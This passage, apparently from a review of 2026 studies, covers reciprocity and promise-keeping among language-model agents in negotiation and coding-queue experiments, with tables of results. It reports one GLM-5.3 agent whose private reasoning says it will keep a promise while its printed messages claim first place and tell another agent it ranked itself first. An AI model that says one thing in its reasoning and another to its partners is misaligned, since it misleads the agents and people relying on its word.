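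Both models are well behind current models. Sarker and colleagues focused on them partly because DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed more than 94% of the time without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

### Favours between coding agents

In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), agents could remember particular promises, whereas trust scores reduce a partner's past to a number. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program by studying how it behaved, but they shared one machine for running anything. Before each session they bid credits for a place in the queue, sent one another private messages, and voted on the order. Each agent had a deadline, and waiting in the queue used up its time. The agents worked through up to four programming tasks in a row, so if one gave up its place, another could return the favor in a later round or task.

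Some agents did offer favours on these terms. One with a losing bid agreed to a low place in the queue and asked the others to support it in later rounds if its bid was comparable to theirs. Language-model judges labelled each round of negotiation by the behaviours it contained. The table shows two of these behaviours for the first task: reciprocity, which means making a concession conditional on a future action, and loyalty, which means giving up a better option to honour an existing arrangement.

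| Model | Rounds with reciprocity | Rounds with loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 11% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | none |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | none |

When GLM-5.3 had no memory of earlier rounds, its reciprocity fell from 18% to zero. This is partly because the prompt for agents without that history included instructions to reason only from the current round and not to claim that anyone had said anything before.

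Agents kept at least some of their promises, but Kumar and colleagues do not report what share. The loyalty figures are the closest available measure, but they can't be converted into that share because one arrangement may come up several times and another may never fall due.

The individual cases are mixed. In one run, a GLM-5.3 agent went first in round 3 after promising to back its rival the next time they tied exactly. They tied in round 4, and the agent wrote in its private reasoning that it was keeping the promise and ranking the rival first. But in the messages printed for that round, it asked the rival for first place and told a third agent that it had ranked itself first. Either it changed its vote before the end, or the extracts come from different stages. Another agent planned to vote as it had promised, but it expected the combined votes to leave it in third place either way,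 so keeping its promise probably wouldn't affect its position.

Two Kimi K3 agents disagreed openly about repayment. In round 19 their bids were equal, and one gave way because the other needed less time. In round 31 they tied again with the roles reversed, and the agent that had benefited in round 19 argued that the tighter deadline should now decide. Two other agents sided with the one that had given way.

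Many of these promises were also easy to escape, because an agent that had promised to yield at the next exact tie could avoid yielding by bidding one credit more. Kumar and colleagues found that reciprocity and loyalty became less common as bids rose over time. With GLM-5.3, the median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last. The reports that agents wrote after each task may have contributed, because they encouraged agents to drop any strategy that had not led to a finished program. One GLM-5.2 agent told another that, in their reports, they had both blamed deals to take turns for their missed deadlines.

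The coding agents traded a concession now for a conditional claim later, and often argued about whether the conditions had been met. These exchanges are reciprocal, but they are not tit-for-tat, which involves no promises or negotiated terms.

### An instruction to reciprocate

Telling an agent to play tit-for-tat seems a more direct way to get it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. A seller with costs of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargained repeatedly over the same kind of item. The agents were given seven prompts, including ones that made them cunning, desperate or concerned with fairness. The tit-for-tat prompt named the strategy and explained it in two sentences. The first was "If your opponent is cooperating with you, you should also cooperate," and the second told the agent not to cooperate if the opponent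 didn't.

The prompt doesn't define cooperation in terms of prices. Suppose a seller is asking 60 and the buyer raises an offer from 45 to 47. If cooperating means making a concession, the seller should match it and ask 58. If it means offering a fair price, the buyer is not cooperating, because 47 would give the buyer 16 of the 20 to be shared, and the seller should stay at 60. If it means being polite, the seller's reply depends on the buyer's wording. The prompt also doesn't specify whether the agent should respond to the last offer or to the last deal. A buyer who paid a generous 58 yesterday and opens at 44 today is cooperating if the agent judges by the last deal, but not if it judges by the last offer.

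Liu and colleagues compared rewards but did not check whether the prompted agent matched concessions. Rewards depend on the final price, and a sale at 53 could result from matching, splitting the difference or giving in. In their tests, no prompt did best against every opponent. They also proved that no single policy could. Their proof uses a hypothetical opponent who accepts a deal only if the first message uses the wording that the policy is least likely to produce. Such an opponent is far-fetched, but Axelrod proved something similar for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

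The main purpose of the study was to help an agent adapt to a particular opponent. In Liu and colleagues' method, opponent simulation, the agent proceeds as follows on each turn:

1. It thinks of five different strategies and writes a message for each. Tit-for-tat may be one of them.
2. A second language model reads the record of earlier negotiations and plays the part of the opponent. When unsure how the opponent would respond, it assumes the response that is best for the agent, which encourages the agent to try new things.
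3. The agent plays out each of the five messages against this imitation until the negotiation ends, then sends the one that led to the highest reward.

Leslie Downing's program in Axelrod's first tournament worked on a similar principle. An agent of this kind makes concessions when it predicts that they will benefit it, whether or not the other side has earned them. Its simulations also stop at the end of the current negotiation, so it ignores the possibility that a hard bargain now might make the opponent less generous in later ones.

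The next table shows how much the method changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward against three other models, relative to playing normally. For comparison, it also shows the effect of letting Gemini think for longer.

| Opponent | Longer thinking, as buyer | Longer thinking, as seller | Simulation, as buyer | Simulation, as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +6.9 | +4.9 |
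| Qwen3 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | −2.2 | +1.7 | +5.6 | +5.2 |

Liu and colleagues report that the method also beat three kinds of opponent that used other techniques to learn from earlier negotiations. None of these opponents had the tit-for-tat prompt, which was used only in the comparison of the seven prompts. So the results do not show how well simulation works against a reciprocating partner, or whether such a partner would eventually punish it.

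### A formula that reciprocates

Having code set the prices removes the ambiguity about what counts as a concession. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) proposes a system for brokers who negotiate with trucking companies over the price of moving a load. A formula sets every price, and a language model only turns the prices into sentences. The paper compares several formulas in 105,000 simulated negotiations of up to ten rounds, without using a language model.

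One of the formulas was generous tit-for-tat, in which the broker raised its offer by as many dollars as the carrier had just lowered its price. If the carrier's concession was less than 5% of the room the broker had left to raise its offer, the broker had a 30% chance of conceding 15% of that room anyway. The table compares this rule with time-based schedules. Savings range from 0, when the broker paid the top of the price range, to 1, when it paid the bottom. The last column counts failed talks as zero.

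| Broker's rule | Talks ending in a deal | Savings in completed deals | Average savings over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede late | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.48 |
| Concede steadily | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.47 |
| Concede early | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.46 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.46 |
| The researchers' own schedule | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.45 |

By this measure, tit-for-tat did about as well as the rest. It averaged 66.5%, but results varied widely between carriers. It reached a deal every time with carriers that conceded steadily, that waited until the deadline approached, or that played tit-for-tat themselves. When both sides play tit-for-tat, the broker's generosity can supply the first concession, which neither of two strict matchers would make. It reached a deal with 26.1% of hardliners but only 6.5% of "anchoring" carriers. The hardliner rate was higher than any other formula's,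 which Nguyen and colleagues credit to tit-for-tat's occasional unreturned concessions.

An anchoring carrier opens near the top of the range, makes one large concession and then comes down by only 2% of the range each round. On a load priced between $1,800 and $2,400, that is $12. If the broker matches each step, the gap shrinks by $24 a round, so a $300 gap would take 13 rounds to close. That is too slow to reach a deal, because the negotiation lasts at most ten rounds and this carrier leaves after the ninth if the broker is still offering less than $2,100.

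The broker's generosity may not help much either, because the rule counts a concession as small only if it is less than 5% of the broker's remaining room. A $12 step meets that definition only while the broker has more than $240 of room left. Once the broker has less than that, steps of this size count as adequate and the broker just matches them.

Difficult carriers also asked for more than the broker was initially willing to pay. The broker's target price started at the middle of the range, but a hardliner walked away unless the broker had covered 60% of the range by round 8. A random change in the target during the talks could make such a deal possible. Without that change, no method of conceding could close many of these deals.

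### Instruction and code compared

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the programmed carriers with language models instructed to play the same roles. The tit-for-tat instructions were more specific than Liu and colleagues' prompt. They set the carrier's opening price and told it to mirror the broker's concessions and to leave if the talks stalled three times. The broker used the researchers' own schedule throughout.

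| Carrier | Deals, coded | Deals, instructed | Broker's savings, coded | Broker's savings, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Tit-for-tat | 93.3% | 91.7% | 0.687 | 0.764 |
| Waits for the deadline | 100.0% | 71.6% | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| Anchoring | 24.4% | 63.0% | 0.383 | 0.557 |
| Hardliner | 4.4% | 52.9% | 0.409 | 0.658 |

The two tit-for-tat carriers reached deals about equally often, but the instructed one settled for less. On a $600 range, the difference in savings is about $46. The instructed carrier also settled sooner, after an average of 5.9 rounds instead of 7.4. It may have conceded more than it received, though part of the difference could come from its opening price, which was slightly lower than its instructions required. Nguyen and colleagues compared only the outcomes, so the similar rate of agreement does not prove that the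 instructed carrier mirrored the broker move by move.

Code was clearly more reliable than instructions for the two toughest roles. The instructed hardliners made deals twelve times as often as the coded ones, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the instructed agents sometimes ignored their walk-away point. The coded figures come from only 45 negotiations per carrier, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It also fits the tendency of many language models to concede too readily.

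A different weakness appeared in an experiment where a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, acted as the broker and chose its own prices. It reached a deal in 69.6% of talks with the coded carriers, slightly more than the formula's 64.4%. But the published figures imply that it did so with only about 60% of the tit-for-tat carriers, compared with the formula's 93.3%. This may be because it lowered its own earlier offers an average of 2.64 times per negotiation. Its prompt told it to start low and work upward but did not forbid lowering an offer. A carrier that mirrors concessions has none to return when the broker lowers its offer, so erratic offers can be especially damaging with a reciprocating partner.

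When tit-for-tat is coded as a rule and a language model only words the messages, the results show what the rule achieves, but not whether the model is disposed to reciprocate. When a model is instructed to play tit-for-tat, the results show how well it can follow the rule, which depends on how the prompt defines it. Even a precise instruction may not produce reciprocity, just as making agents pair every concession with a demand did not make them respond to each other's trades. The first two studies come closer to testing for a disposition, because nobody told their agents to repay favours. But Sarker and colleagues' agents used trust to reach more deals only with guidance, and Kumar and colleagues' agents were told to decide mainly by price, which may have made them less reciprocal.

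The pause test described earlier could separate a model's own tendency to reciprocate from its obedience to instructions. An experimenter would run the test on the same model with and without a tit-for-tat instruction that defines a concession in dollars. The run without the instruction would measure the model's own tendency, and the difference between the two runs would measure the instruction's effect.
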